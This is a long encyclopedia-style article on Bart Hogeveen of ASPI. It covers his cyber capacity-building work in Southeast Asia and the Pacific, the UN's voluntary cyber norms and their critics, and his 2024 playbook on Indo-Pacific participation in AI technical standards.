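# Bart Hogeveen on AI governance and Indo-Pacific technology diplomacy

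## Hogeveen's career and his work on building cyber capacity

Bart Hogeveen is a Dutch policy analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. He writes about how states agree on rules for cyberspace and artificial intelligence, and how the smaller states of the Indo-Pacific can help shape those rules. On cyberspace, he argues that governments already have a usable set of voluntary UN norms and should implement them. On AI, he and three co-authors argued in 2024 that governance should be built on technical standards, and that Indo-Pacific governments should take part while experts draft them. In February 2025, he and Malki Opatha proposed a regional agreement on AI. Small states need trained officials to do this work, and Hogeveen spent several years training them before he wrote about AI.

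### Career

Hogeveen was a training and research fellow at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch institute for international relations, until 2017, according to its magazine, Clingendael Spectator. The Australian Institute of International Affairs (2018) wrote that he had also worked for the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch defence department and several NATO and EU missions, but gave no dates. By August 2018 he was an analyst with ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, and by December he ran its cyber capacity-building programmes. Development Asia noted that in that role he also sat on the advisory board of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a platform for governments and organisations that fund or provide cyber capacity building.

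In April 2025 the Estonian think tank ICDS listed Hogeveen as deputy director (policy) of ASPI's cyber, technology and security programme and ASPI's resident representative in Europe, and credited him with originating ASPI's work on putting international cyber rules into practice. By March 2026 he was a senior fellow and ASPI's director for Europe, and his subject had widened. *The EU-Australia security and defence agreement* (Hogeveen, 2026) dealt mainly with defence procurement, hybrid threats and economic coercion, with AI as one item in a long annex. He raised a familiar concern that the agreement is not binding and that earlier EU-Australia initiatives had stalled for lack of people and projects. Without both, he expected the new agreement to remain "largely declaratory".

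### ASPI and its funding

The Australian Government founded ASPI in 2001 to provide advice on defence and strategy from outside the Department of Defence, and still owns it outright. The defence minister appoints the governing council, which includes a nominee of the opposition leader. The institute had 66 staff in June 2025, according to ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025).

Most of ASPI's funding comes from the Australian government. In 2019–20, while Hogeveen's programme for Southeast Asia was running, core funding from the Department of Defence made up 35% of its revenue and other payments from federal agencies made up 32% (ASPI, 2021). In 2023–24, when he and his co-authors published their playbook on AI standards, those shares were 32.8% and 28.8%, with another 14.1% from overseas governments (ASPI, 2025). The British and Australian foreign ministries backed the programme that produced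 his 2022 guide to the UN cyber norms.

According to ASPI's 2024–25 accounts, the US State Department paid it about A$792,000 for three projects, more than half of what it received from foreign governments that year. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google and Oracle paid a combined A$370,000. These companies have a commercial interest in technology rules, but the accounts don't list work on AI standards as a purpose of any of their payments. Payments for work on norms were smaller, such as A$35,286 from the Asia Foundation for training.

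In 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra issued a list of fourteen grievances, the tenth of which was the Australian Government's funding of ASPI. In 2024 the government had Peter Varghese, a former head of its foreign ministry, review its funding of outside security research. In the *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work*, Varghese concluded that the system was "not broken" but had considerable room for improvement. Capital Brief reported that he called the sector's output "overall mixed" but declined to grade individual recipients. He recommended placing a Defence Department observer on ASPI's council, ending federal funding for its Washington office, and replacing direct operating funds with competitive grants from 2027. The government also agreed that ministers would set research priorities for the sector every year.

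ASPI's defenders saw the Varghese review's proposals as a threat to independence. *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence*, published on ASPI's own site, The Strategist, argued that a body created to contest official advice cannot do so while officials tighten their control over it. Strategic Analysis Australia, a separate organisation, welcomed some proposals, such as more secondments between departments and think tanks, but expected most of them to constrain researchers. In October 2025, ASPI told a Senate committee that it discloses every funding source and has no institutional views because its analysts publish under their own names.

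Funding disclosures show who paid for Hogeveen's work, but not whether the funders' interests influenced the choice of subject. This concern is greatest with the foreign ministries that funded it, because they had their own positions in the UN talks his courses covered.

### Norms, technical standards and capacity building

In this field, a norm is a voluntary, non-binding statement of what states should and should not do. Under one of the UN's eleven cyber norms, for example, states should not attack another country's computer emergency response team, the specialists who deal with attacks on its networks.

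A technical standard is a document, agreed by experts and approved by a recognised body, that specifies how a product or process should be designed or perform. For example, a phone from one manufacturer can connect to a router from another because both follow the Wi-Fi standard set by IEEE, an engineering association.

Capacity building means training, advice and funding that help a state carry out policies it has agreed to. One example is a course for the staff of a new emergency response team.

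Norms apply to governments. Ignoring one is not in itself illegal, and any consequences are political. Standards apply mostly to engineers and companies. They are usually voluntary too, but a phone that doesn't follow the Wi-Fi standard won't connect, so much of the pressure to comply comes from the market. Capacity building sets no rules of its own. It matters because a state can agree to a norm, or send a delegate to a standards meeting, without having anyone at home who knows what to do next.

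### The programme for Southeast Asia, 2019–2021

In August 2018, Hogeveen argued for training in *Promoting stability in ASEAN's cyberspace*, published in Clingendael Spectator. ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, had talked about cyber norms for years but committed to little, and he gave three reasons for this. Its members had hardly taken part in the UN expert groups that wrote the norms. The norms dealt with international conflict, which was not what worried most governments in the region. Officials also felt too inexperienced to speak confidently in the debate.

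Some regional experts had told Hogeveen that promoting norms in ASEAN was futile. He disagreed, partly because he thought outside powers could exploit the region's divisions. Internet access was 86% in places like Singapore and Brunei and 26% in Laos and Myanmar. A few militaries were openly building cyber forces, while others disclosed nothing. China's idea of cyber sovereignty, under which each state may control the internet within its borders, appealed to many of these governments. He argued that they needed to work out how the UN recommendations applied to their own problems before anyone could expect them to commit.

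In September 2018 ASEAN's cyber security ministers subscribed in principle to the eleven norms in a 2015 UN expert report and decided to focus on regional training to implement them. According to Cybil Portal's *Supporting the Implementation of the UN Norms of Responsible State Behaviour*, ASPI's programme ran from January 2019 to June 2021 with British and Australian support. It aimed to explain the UN process, including confidence-building measures and international law; to build the skills of key officials and the think-tank experts around them; and to encourage ASEAN governments to speak up in regional and global forums. ASPI called its method "train and assist" and tailored activities to each country.

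The programme's flyer, Cybil Portal's *Responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*, shows that the organisers planned closely around the UN's calendar. Two new UN groups were starting work in 2019, including the first Open-Ended Working Group, the predecessor of the group that sat from 2021 to 2025. The 2019 group held its organisational meeting on 3–4 June, and the first regional workshop was due in Kuala Lumpur a week later. The first national training was scheduled for August, just before the group's September session, and the second regional workshop for the end of November, days before its December meeting. The draft calendar had three regional workshops and five national trainings between June 2019 and June 2020. The main audience was officials from national cyber and diplomatic agencies, joined by the ASEAN Secretariat at the regional workshops and by selected academics, think-tank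 staff and industry experts.

The training taught officials about a negotiation and prepared them to take part in it. An official could learn the history of a norm one week and soon after sit behind a country nameplate while others argued over it. The program's reach was limited, since five national trainings could not cover all ten states then in ASEAN.

ASPI also planned training materials and a report on implementation in each country. The most visible product is the norms guide, which Hogeveen based mainly on the workshops and trainings, adding open-source research and examples of practice from the region.

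### The Pacific islands report

A second project at the same time dealt with the more basic problem of putting government services online. In May 2017 officials from Fiji, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu attended a conference in Tallinn run by Estonia's e-Governance Academy, a non-profit consultancy, and asked for help with this. ASPI and the academy set up the project in response. Australia's Cyber Cooperation Program funded it, and Hogeveen was its contact.

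Hogeveen was wary of treating the problem as one of cables and computers. *The changing dynamics of internet governance in the South Pacific* (Hogeveen, 2018) listed as obstacles difficult geography, few customers, too few people to maintain modern systems, and social reluctance to use online health care and education. Vanuatu scored 34.2 out of 100 on ASPI's index of cyber maturity.

The partners began with a baseline assessment of six countries, the five from Tallinn plus Papua New Guinea. They then held a seminar in Tonga for 22 participants, sent experts to Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu, and brought 28 people to Canberra in October 2019 to discuss the findings, according to the e-Governance Academy's *Awareness raising of Pacific Island Development Aid Countries*. Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands each received specific recommendations and a roadmap. Hannes Astok, the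 academy's development director, worked on the project in the region for three months in the first half of 2019.

The resulting study, *ICT for development in the Pacific islands*, defines e-government as government's use of information technology to improve its internal processes and connect with citizens and businesses. Its main finding, a fairly upbeat one, is that all six countries had the essential foundations. They had government broadband networks linking departments, schools and hospitals, as well as central data centres. They also had strategies and policies on paper and a growing set of online services, from fisheries data to weather forecasts. Much of the potential remained unused, while citizens were asking for more and donors increasingly wanted to deliver their aid digitally. The study ends with four recommendations on how donors should plan future support. A central concern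 is how to coordinate technology investments, and the e-Governance Academy presented the study as a way to judge whether regional approaches could help countries short of money and staff.

### Lasting ability or dependence

The records of both projects count workshops and participants but don't measure what officials could do afterwards. Any judgement of the projects' effects has to rest on what governments did later, which many other events could also have influenced.

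The best evidence of lasting cyber capacity in Southeast Asia is the checklist that ASEAN (2025) published for carrying out the eleven norms, which has a section on each norm. Two UN bodies, the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the disarmament research institute UNIDIR, helped to produce it, and it is unclear how much ASPI's earlier courses contributed. Still, governments that Hogeveen had described in 2018 as too unsure to join the debate now had their own working document. Thailand went further and published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

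In March 2025, however, Hogeveen's former employer was still teaching the same UN framework to ASEAN officials, in a four-day online course described in Clingendael's *ASEAN diplomats and officials strengthen cyber capacity and knowledge* (2025). By July it had also trained 30 Thai professionals in partnership with a Thai foreign ministry institute. Some repetition is normal because officials change jobs, but the continued courses suggest that governments in the region have not yet fully taken over the teaching.

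ASPI's own research was less encouraging. With the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, it examined seven Indo-Pacific countries, including the ASEAN members Cambodia and Indonesia. *To regulate cyber behaviour, listen to Indo-Pacific voices*, published in The Strategist, reports that the researchers found no common understanding of the norms and inconsistent domestic policies. ASPI had little reason to exaggerate the failure, since it had spent years teaching those norms. In APLN's *After the Checklist*, Priyandita (2026) called the checklist "a genuine achievement" but saw a real risk of "an annual box-ticking ritual" in which governments recite its language and never pay for the substance. This evidence suggests that the training improved knowledge, but that governments now lack money and political will, which more workshops won't provide.

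Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands received roadmaps from the same project, which allows a rough comparison. Papua New Guinea's government began pushing agencies onto a shared cloud system in 2023, and nearly 90% of them had joined by the end of 2024, Waide reported for the broadcaster RNZ. Biometric Update's *Pacific Island Countries face fragile digital transformation push* listed Solomon Islands among the countries still struggling, held back by isolation and limited resources. The article describes research that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) based on closed-door meetings with officials and industry. Two cases are weak evidence, and nothing links the cloud system to the 2019 roadmap. But such different results after similar advice suggest that domestic resources and political backing matter most.

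Dependence can also let donors choose the agenda. The law professor Jane Kelsey, whom Netana-Williams interviewed about a regional e-commerce strategy, said that Australian and New Zealand aid often follows the donors' economic and foreign policy interests, and that island states could become more dependent as a result. Hogeveen's 2018 article on the South Pacific gives her some support, since it urged Australia and its partners to invest more in order to "further our international cyber agenda", by which he meant an open internet that governments do not run. The Tallinn request is evidence against her view, because island officials asked first. A programme can serve both sides, but when their interests differ, the donor is better placed to decide what happens next.

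Practitioners at a Southeast Asian policy dialogue run by ORF America advised tying training to a specific operation or policy result and holding it in the country concerned. ASPI's national sessions and UN-linked timetable partly followed this advice. Neither remedy deals with the number of donors. The Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, found that the number of governments giving aid in the Pacific had doubled since 2011 while the total amount barely grew, and every extra donor brings paperwork for the same few officials. Hogeveen made a similar complaint on Australia's behalf in 2026, when he wrote that overlapping European initiatives put a disproportionate burden on its smaller bureaucracy. Ministries in Solomon Islands presumably have much more trouble keeping up with their partners than Canberra does.

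## Voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

The voluntary norms that Hogeveen taught in Southeast Asia grew out of a 1998 Russian proposal for a binding agreement on cyber security. Other states would not accept one, so Russia suggested that the UN convene small groups of government experts instead. James A. Lewis of the American think tank CSIS recounts this history in *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary for the British institute RUSI. The first group, in 2004, failed because the United States objected. Later groups got further, and in 2015 one agreed on eleven norms, which the UN General Assembly endorsed by consensus the same year. Lewis considers that agreement the high point of the UN talks.

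### The eleven norms

The norms are part of a larger UN framework. States also agree that existing international law, above all the UN Charter, applies to their conduct in cyberspace. The rest of the framework consists of capacity building and confidence-building measures, such as contact lists that make misunderstandings less likely. International law is binding, unlike the norms, but few governments have explained how they think it applies. Bich Tran's *Southeast Asia’s Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (RSIS, 2025) cites an estimate that 37 governments had done so by November 2025, with Singapore and Thailand the only ASEAN members among them.

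Officials call the norms 13(a) to 13(k), after the paragraph of the 2015 report that lists them. Kerttunen and Tikk (2021), in *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice*, give each one a short title. Sorted by purpose, they are roughly as follows:

- Four limit a state's own conduct. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts (c), should respect human rights and privacy (e), should not damage another state's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid (f), and should not harm emergency response teams (k).
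- Four are about dealing with other states. Governments should cooperate on security (a), weigh all relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident (b), work together against crime and terrorism (d), and respond to requests for help (h).
- Three are about security at home. Governments should protect their own critical infrastructure (g), keep the supply chain for digital products secure (i), and encourage people to report software vulnerabilities (j).

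Hogeveen described the norms' purpose as deliberately narrow in *Which practices help us maintain a secure cyberspace in the Asia Pacific* (2020), an article for APNIC, the region's internet address registry. They are meant to prevent or contain the worst incidents, which are those that states cause, intentionally or accidentally, during political, military or economic conflicts.

In 2017 ASEAN's ministers only "noted" the UN recommendations, Hogeveen wrote in Clingendael Spectator the following year. In September 2018 they subscribed to the recommendations in principle, which left open what any of them would do. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to subscribe, according to its draft cyber strategy for 2021–2025.

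### From norms to steps

Hogeveen's norms guide is meant to fill that gap. Its first part explains the process of implementing the norms, and the second gives practical guidance. ASPI also intended it as a contribution to the UN and ASEAN working groups on norms.

Hogeveen applied this approach to the supply-chain norm in a 2020 article for APNIC. The norm calls for "reasonable steps" to keep products trustworthy, a phrase open to many interpretations. He acknowledged that some people connect the norm with Western restrictions on the technology companies Huawei and Kaspersky, but he focused on more routine measures. A government could endorse a set of agreed practices for routing internet traffic securely and encourage its network operators to adopt them. It could also join the Common Criteria, a 1998 arrangement under which members, of which there were 31 by 2020, recognise each other's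 security certificates for products. He noted that much of this work happens out of diplomats' sight and regardless of whether UN talks succeed. ASPI was then collecting examples from governments, companies and engineers through an online campaign.

Kerttunen and Tikk wrote their guide on the same principle, but drew on published national strategies from around the world. They found that every country had already taken some of the recommended steps, often without considering international peace. This is encouraging for a small government faced with eleven abstractly worded norms. It also makes the norms' effect hard to measure, because a state that sets up an emergency response team for its own reasons appears to be complying with a norm its officials may never have read.

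### Norm 13(c) and the scam centres

Under norm 13(c), a state should not "knowingly allow" others to use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts" carried out with digital technology. In law, an internationally wrongful act is a state's breach of its international obligations. Read strictly, the norm therefore covers one government's hackers operating from another country, but not ordinary fraud.

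Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm C* summarises guidance that UN experts added in 2021. If a government traces an attack on its hospitals to a server abroad, it should notify the country where the server is. That country should acknowledge the message, which doesn't mean accepting the accusation, and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened. If it lacks the skills to stop the attack, it should consider asking another state or a company for help. Nobody expects it to monitor everything on its networks, and the server's location does not by itself make the country responsible for the attack.

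Singapore's and Malaysia's cyber agencies introduced ASEAN's much more detailed checklist in October 2024, according to RSIS's *How ASEAN’s cybersecurity push could protect people and economies*. It lists 29 steps for norm 13(c) alone, sorted by the kind of agency that would carry them out. All are voluntary, and states can choose those that suit their priorities and means.

| Area | Number of steps | Example |
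|---|---|---|
| Policy | 6 | Adopt a strategy that provides for detecting and interrupting malicious activity |
| Operational | 10 | Open channels through which other states can report misuse |
| Technical | 8 | Secure the expertise to disrupt attacks launched from national territory |
| Legal | 3 | Train police and empower them to arrest attackers inside the country |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Take part in regional talks on the norms |

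The checklist and Hogeveen's guide have the same aim, but that is not evidence that one influenced the other. ASPI does not appear in ASEAN's acknowledgements.

Many of the steps are general good practice. Setting up a national emergency response team and regularly maintaining equipment both appear under 13(a), 13(b) and 13(c). A government could complete much of the list without looking into what people are doing on its territory.

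In several Southeast Asian countries, criminal groups defraud people online from compounds known as scam centres. RSIS's Tran treats these centres as a violation of norm 13(c), but norm 13(d), on crime, fits better because the fraudsters are mostly private criminals. Choosing the better norm would not have closed any compounds, however. Tran reports that the centres have persisted because of corruption, with local authorities allegedly ignoring them in exchange for personal gain.

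None of the 29 steps deals with corruption. They would help police who want to raid a compound but don't know how to preserve the evidence on its computers, though they offer little where police are being paid to stay away. Hogeveen's guide has the same limit, since advice on implementing a norm is only useful to a government that wants to implement it. Tran suggests using the UN Convention against Cybercrime to freeze the operators' assets, along with its round-the-clock assistance network. This is a sensible addition, although someone in authority still has to make the request.

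### What the Open-Ended Working Group achieved

While ASEAN was writing its checklist, all UN member states were negotiating in the Open-Ended Working Group, which ended in July 2025 with a consensus report. Later that month, Hogeveen and Gatra Priyandita, an ASPI analyst who works on cyber diplomacy, gave it a mixed review in *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda for UN cyber* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025).

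They credited Singapore, which chaired the group, with keeping the UN framework alive in a bad period for diplomacy. The group agreed to set up a permanent successor and created a directory of contacts, which they likened to an emergency phone book for states. It also created a global checklist for implementing the norms, separate from ASEAN's. More countries, including South Korea and Colombia, declared how they think international law applies. Delegates from Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific became more prominent, partly because Australia and others paid for fellowships. Both ASEAN and the Pacific Islands Forum presented common positions.

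They complained mainly that the group had focused on institutions and procedure while the attacks continued. In the week before the article appeared, NATO condemned Russian cyberattacks on its members, Britain sanctioned Russian military intelligence, and Singapore was dealing with an attacker linked to China. Meanwhile, the same disputes kept recurring in the UN talks without progress. Russia, China and many developing countries wanted a binding treaty. Canada and Chile wanted companies and civil society groups to take part without restrictions. Switzerland and Australia wanted the group to support applying the laws of war to cyberspace. Others argued over whether to discuss misinformation and AI-generated content.

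In their article, Priyandita and Hogeveen argued that China had become the central player in the talks, which the United States and Russia had dominated since 1998. China blocked wider participation by non-governmental groups and insisted on a veto over which ones could attend. It supported principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention but rejected the obligations that follow from the law of state responsibility. The final report omitted a draft paragraph suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory, meaning hackers who act for a government without formally belonging to it. The paragraph would have strengthened norm 13(c), and its removal left governments more room to deny involvement.

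They also attribute part of the change to personnel. Michele Markoff, the longtime US lead, retired in 2022, and the State Department's cyber bureau then fell into internal disputes. Australia's lead negotiators had moved on, Russia had lost its veteran, and many European governments were sending more junior people. China's Wang Lei was now the longest-serving delegate and was using that experience well. Training programmes for small states rarely address the loss of experienced negotiators, which in this case was worst among the governments that fund the programmes.

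In his account for RUSI, Lewis agrees that China and Russia resist outside participation, but says that other states with advanced cyber capabilities are also unwilling to discuss them in front of outsiders, and that wider participation makes meaningful agreement harder. He also finds China more open than before to discussing international law. If he is right, replacing the lost Western negotiators would help less than Priyandita and Hogeveen hoped, because the biggest obstacles serve the interests of several major powers.

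Priyandita and Hogeveen wanted Australia to stay pragmatic by strengthening confidence-building measures, promoting transparency and turning the norms into practical work in its region. They also called for a new agenda, developed with partners, that would address the causes of cyber insecurity and involve more countries, but they didn't say what should be on it. Lewis suggests two specific norms, one against planting malware in another country's infrastructure in peacetime for later use and one against stealing commercial secrets. He doesn't expect countries to agree to either soon.

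### Do voluntary norms work?

One objection to the norms is that states ignore them. In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Joe Devanny (2025), who teaches war studies at King's College London, argues that the eleven norms are at best statements of the obvious. At worst, he thinks, governments break them so routinely that the whole exercise is discredited. He singles out the norms on misuse of territory, critical infrastructure and emergency response teams. Cybercrime has grown since 2015, and the planting of malware in infrastructure also appears to have got worse. Russia has sheltered cybercriminals with surprisingly little damage to its reputation.

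In 2022 Hogeveen suggested that the norms represent what states believe is acceptable in cyberspace. Devanny replies that they may represent only what diplomats say is acceptable, while the same governments' military and intelligence agencies defend their own interests or carry on as before. This is a strong point, and Hogeveen's own programme illustrates it, since the diplomats and cyber officials who took his courses are rarely the people running offensive operations. In 2026 Priyandita similarly questioned whether knowledge of the norms had reached Southeast Asia's defence ministries, telecommunications regulators and infrastructure operators.

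Still, frequent violations don't prove that a norm has no effect. Nobody knows how many attacks on hospitals or power grids governments would have ordered without one. Devanny's examples come from the norms that restrain states, but most of the other norms ask for cooperation or better security at home, where a government may fall short because it lacks staff and equipment. Guides and checklists can help with that, and Devanny calls capacity building arguably the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy. The case for Hogeveen's approach is therefore much stronger for the supply-chain norm than for the norm against attacking infrastructure.

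Lewis also sees accountability as the chief problem. No agreed system exists for checking whether states comply, and he thinks an international inspectorate would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. The UN's own checklist includes steps as undemanding as acknowledging receipt of a message. But he does not blame the problem only on the norms being voluntary. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which governments restrain missile exports, is also non-binding, and he says its members have rarely broken its rules. They agree on the danger and share intelligence about who is doing what. Major cyber powers have no such common view, and none will give up offensive operations. Lewis still expects norms to provide a framework for stability in the long term. He offers little evidence for this beyond the history of arms control, where by his own account fear of nuclear war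 drove the talks.

Publicly blaming states for cyberattacks has a poor record of preventing more. In February 2018 the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada held Russia responsible for NotPetya, malware apparently aimed at Ukraine that also hit the shipping company Maersk and India's largest container port. At the time, Hogeveen saw this as like-minded states "drawing a line in the sand". Seven years later, an article he wrote with Priyandita opened with new condemnations of Russia.

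In the August 2026 APLN commentary that warned of box-ticking, Priyandita proposes building up to accountability in stages. Southeast Asian states would first pool threat intelligence and forensic skills and agree on a common standard of evidence. Willing governments would then identify attackers together, at first privately, starting with criminals and proxies because accusing them is less politically risky than accusing a state. Only later would they agree in advance on responses, from joint statements to coordinated indictments. Priyandita separates attribution from response, and concedes that joint condemnation of a state is unrealistic for now. ASEAN works by consensus and dislikes naming and shaming, and its members have very different relationships with the country most often accused.

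The first stage looks worth doing even without the others, because better forensics helps a country regardless of who attacked it. Forensics would probably help less against scam centres because, if Tran is right about corruption, local authorities already know where the compounds are.

### The permanent mechanism since 2026

The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chaired it. According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, states adopted an agenda for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries without objection, and López confirmed four diplomats to guide the thematic groups. Delegates spent the week discussing threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and capacity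 building, and held one session of dialogue with non-governmental participants. Threats received the most attention, according to *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. This was a change from the emphasis that Priyandita and Hogeveen had criticised a year earlier.

The decisions so far are mostly procedural, which is normal for a first year. One of the mechanism's two thematic groups deals with specific security problems and the other with capacity building. Lewis hopes the first will discuss offensive operations and espionage, which earlier talks avoided. Otherwise, he warns, the mechanism could end up like the UN's committee on outer space, which he calls famous for its inaction. Funding is a problem for the second group. In 2025 Devanny noted that the United States and Britain, two of the largest players in cyber diplomacy, were cutting their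 aid programmes and diplomatic staff. A review of the mechanism is proposed for 2031.

New norms are unlikely before then. States rejected both additions proposed in the working group, one on access to technology and one on countermeasures. Lewis would settle for updating the existing eleven norms, which do not address cloud computing or artificial intelligence.

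## Technical standards as the basis of AI governance

Hogeveen's main work on AI, *Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with technical standards rather than norms between states. He wrote it with Arindrajit Basu and Isha Suri of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, and Baani Grewal, a former ASPI analyst. They call it a playbook for policymakers and technologists. Australia's foreign ministry paid for it.

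They argue that laws, norms and ethical principles for AI all depend on technical standards that experts have agreed on. In their view, whoever writes those standards gains commercially and builds their own values into the technology, and most Indo-Pacific states are barely present where standards are written. They conclude that these states should invest in techdiplomacy, the negotiation of technology rules and standards among governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

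### Six instruments of governance

Hogeveen and colleagues compare six ways of governing a technology.

| Instrument | Strength | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| International rules and norms | Set shared expectations, even where domestic law is missing | Not binding, and vague enough for states to interpret as they like |
| Principles and ethical guidelines | Can change as fast as the technology | Companies police themselves, and commercial interests may win |
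| Strategies and road maps | Push ministries towards a common position | Often lapse with a change of government or lack staff and money |
| Legislation | Courts can enforce it | Takes years, and may come too early to judge the risks or too late to prevent harm |
| Use-cases and good practice | Supply evidence for later rules | Bind nobody |
| Technical standards | Set requirements that others can verify | Voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and rarely address ethical questions directly |

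They name no drawback for use-cases, so the drawback in the table is an inference from the role of use-cases as groundwork. They treat the six as parts of one overlapping system in which standards supply the detail. For example, a law can require an AI system to be secure, but an inspector still needs an agreed way to tell whether it is.

The playbook also distinguishes four types of standard. Companies have commercial reasons to follow network standards, such as Wi-Fi and 5G. Enforced standards, such as those for seatbelts, need outside pressure, usually from a government. Product standards specify what a product must do or how its maker must label it. Process standards specify how an organisation should make, test or manage something, as ISO 27001 does for cybersecurity.

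These types overlap because "network" and "enforced" describe why people comply, while "product" and "process" describe what the standard covers. Many standards for AI safety are likely to be enforced process standards. A chatbot still works if its developer skips the risk assessment, so market pressure alone won't make developers do one. Legislation may need standards, as the playbook argues, but standards of this type also have to be backed by law.

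### Commercial gain and values

Technical standards can give companies a commercial advantage. A company that owns a patent needed to meet a standard can collect licence fees from everyone who must use it. Hogeveen and colleagues put the share of patented technology in information and communications standards at around 55%. Standards bodies require patent holders to license on fair terms, but those terms are open to interpretation and hard to enforce. An adopted standard is also difficult to replace, which protects the companies that already comply with it.

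Technical standards also matter in trade law, because the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses international standards as a benchmark when it judges whether a country's technical rules are unjustified trade barriers. In 2022, China raised the proposed EU AI Act in a WTO committee, arguing that the Act would disadvantage Chinese technology in the European market.

Governments can also benefit from starting early. Britain's trade department set up a centre to write a code of good practice for information security, which led to a British standard in 1995. ISO then based its 27000 series, now the global benchmark for cybersecurity, on that standard.

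The evidence on values is thinner. The best example in the playbook is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began in 1986 as a meeting of 21 US-based technologists and now writes the internet's standards. Its work reflects a belief in an open internet, and that belief caused little controversy until more governments sought control over their networks.

Experts may also disagree less than this account implies. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The organisation's membership partly explains this difference. If so, techdiplomacy could bring governments' disputes into technical committees by sending more diplomats to them, a risk the playbook does not weigh.

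### How a standard is made

Several organisations with different members write AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each admit one national body per country, such as Standards Australia. Their joint subcommittee on AI is SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency in which states vote and companies can take part. The IEEE admits individuals and companies, and anyone can join the IETF.

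Most standards bodies follow a similar process. An initiator proposes a standard to fill a gap. Members decide whether to begin work, experts draft the standard and consult on it, and members then vote or seek consensus. Hogeveen and colleagues describe four roles besides the initiator: influencers, whose support a proposal needs; gatekeepers, who set agendas and keep the drafts; decision-makers, who vote; and users, who will have to apply the standard. They advise joining early because changing a draft's direction later is difficult and costly.

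Their main case study is Huawei's failed proposal for "New IP", a new internet protocol, or set of rules by which computers address and send data to each other. Huawei asked the ITU to study it in September 2019, with support from two state-owned Chinese telecommunications companies and a Chinese government think tank. New IP would have redesigned the internet from the top down and added forms of identification besides the IP address. Critics objected that it would give network operators power to control the flow of traffic.

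Huawei renamed its New IP project and took it to other ITU study groups. The government representatives in those groups decided not to discuss it further until the next four-year study term began in March 2022. A consensus formed that New IP failed the first test for any new standard, which is whether it meets a market or technical need. Officials who liaise between standards bodies also agreed that internet standards belonged at the IETF, which was not convinced by New IP.

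Hogeveen and colleagues report a belief that the companies chose the ITU because its Chinese secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, tacitly supported them. Governments clearly think the post matters. Basu described the election to replace Zhao as fiercely contested. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, defeated a Russian candidate who had been a Huawei executive.

The case shows how the roles work and how little a strong position can achieve. Huawei had money, state-owned partners and perhaps an ally in the leadership, but it still couldn't get its study started. That is reassuring for a small state that wants to stop a bad proposal, but one with its own proposal would face the same tests with far fewer allies.

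### Participation in 2024

Hogeveen and colleagues counted who took part in three organisations' work on AI, mostly as it stood in April 2024.

| Organisation | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (SC 42) | People leading or running working groups | Britain, Ireland and Japan 2 each; Canada, China and the United States 1 each |
| ITU | Contributions to AI studies, 2018–2023 | China 10%; Southeast Asia 5.8%, all from Singapore; India 3.2%; Australia and Japan 0.6% each |
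| IEEE | Participants' institutional affiliations | United States 37%; China 18% |

SC 42 is the most productive of the three, having developed or updated about 20 standards in 2022 and 2023. The United States has chaired it since its creation in 2017. Its 38 participating members included Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Singapore, while Indonesia and New Zealand were observers.

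Hogeveen and colleagues conclude from this that no Indo-Pacific standards body or expert was pushing an initiative of its own. Their own count supports that conclusion for South Asia, Southeast Asia and Oceania, but not for the whole region. Japan held two of the leading roles in both the current term and the previous one, South Korea had held one, and China had dropped from five to one.

The ITU percentages count background studies by temporary focus groups that had no mandate to write standards, so a country with a tiny share did not necessarily lose influence over any standard. Japan contributed very little at the ITU but was prominent in SC 42, and may have preferred to work there. Singapore contributed more than India, Australia and Japan combined, which suggests that a small population does not prevent a country from taking part. Money and expertise, both of which Singapore has in plenty,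 probably matter more.

The IEEE's AI committee was small, with 31 listed participants. It had completed three standards and had 21 in draft. Almost all participants came from companies and universities, so the American and Chinese lead reflects where the AI industry is based rather than diplomatic effort.

### The eight recommendations

The playbook ends with eight recommendations for Indo-Pacific governments and standards bodies:

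1. Bring officials, companies, researchers and civil society together in a national or regional AI forum.
2. Decide what AI should and should not do in the country.
3. Take stock of national strengths in AI.
4. Choose the instruments of governance that suit the country.
5. Pick the international forums that matter most.
6. Appoint an ambassador or "sherpa" for standards negotiations.
7. Make standards and the talks behind them more accessible.
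8. Widen participation by region, gender and type of organisation.

The first five proposals are mostly preparation. The sixth is more concrete: a standards envoy modelled on the G20 sherpa, the senior representative who prepares summits for each leader. The envoy would coordinate ministries and industry experts without having authority over them, and would speak for the effort in public. This could help a country like India or Australia, whose experts are scattered across many organisations. It would be less useful to a Pacific island state with hardly any AI engineers, because the envoy would have little to coordinate.

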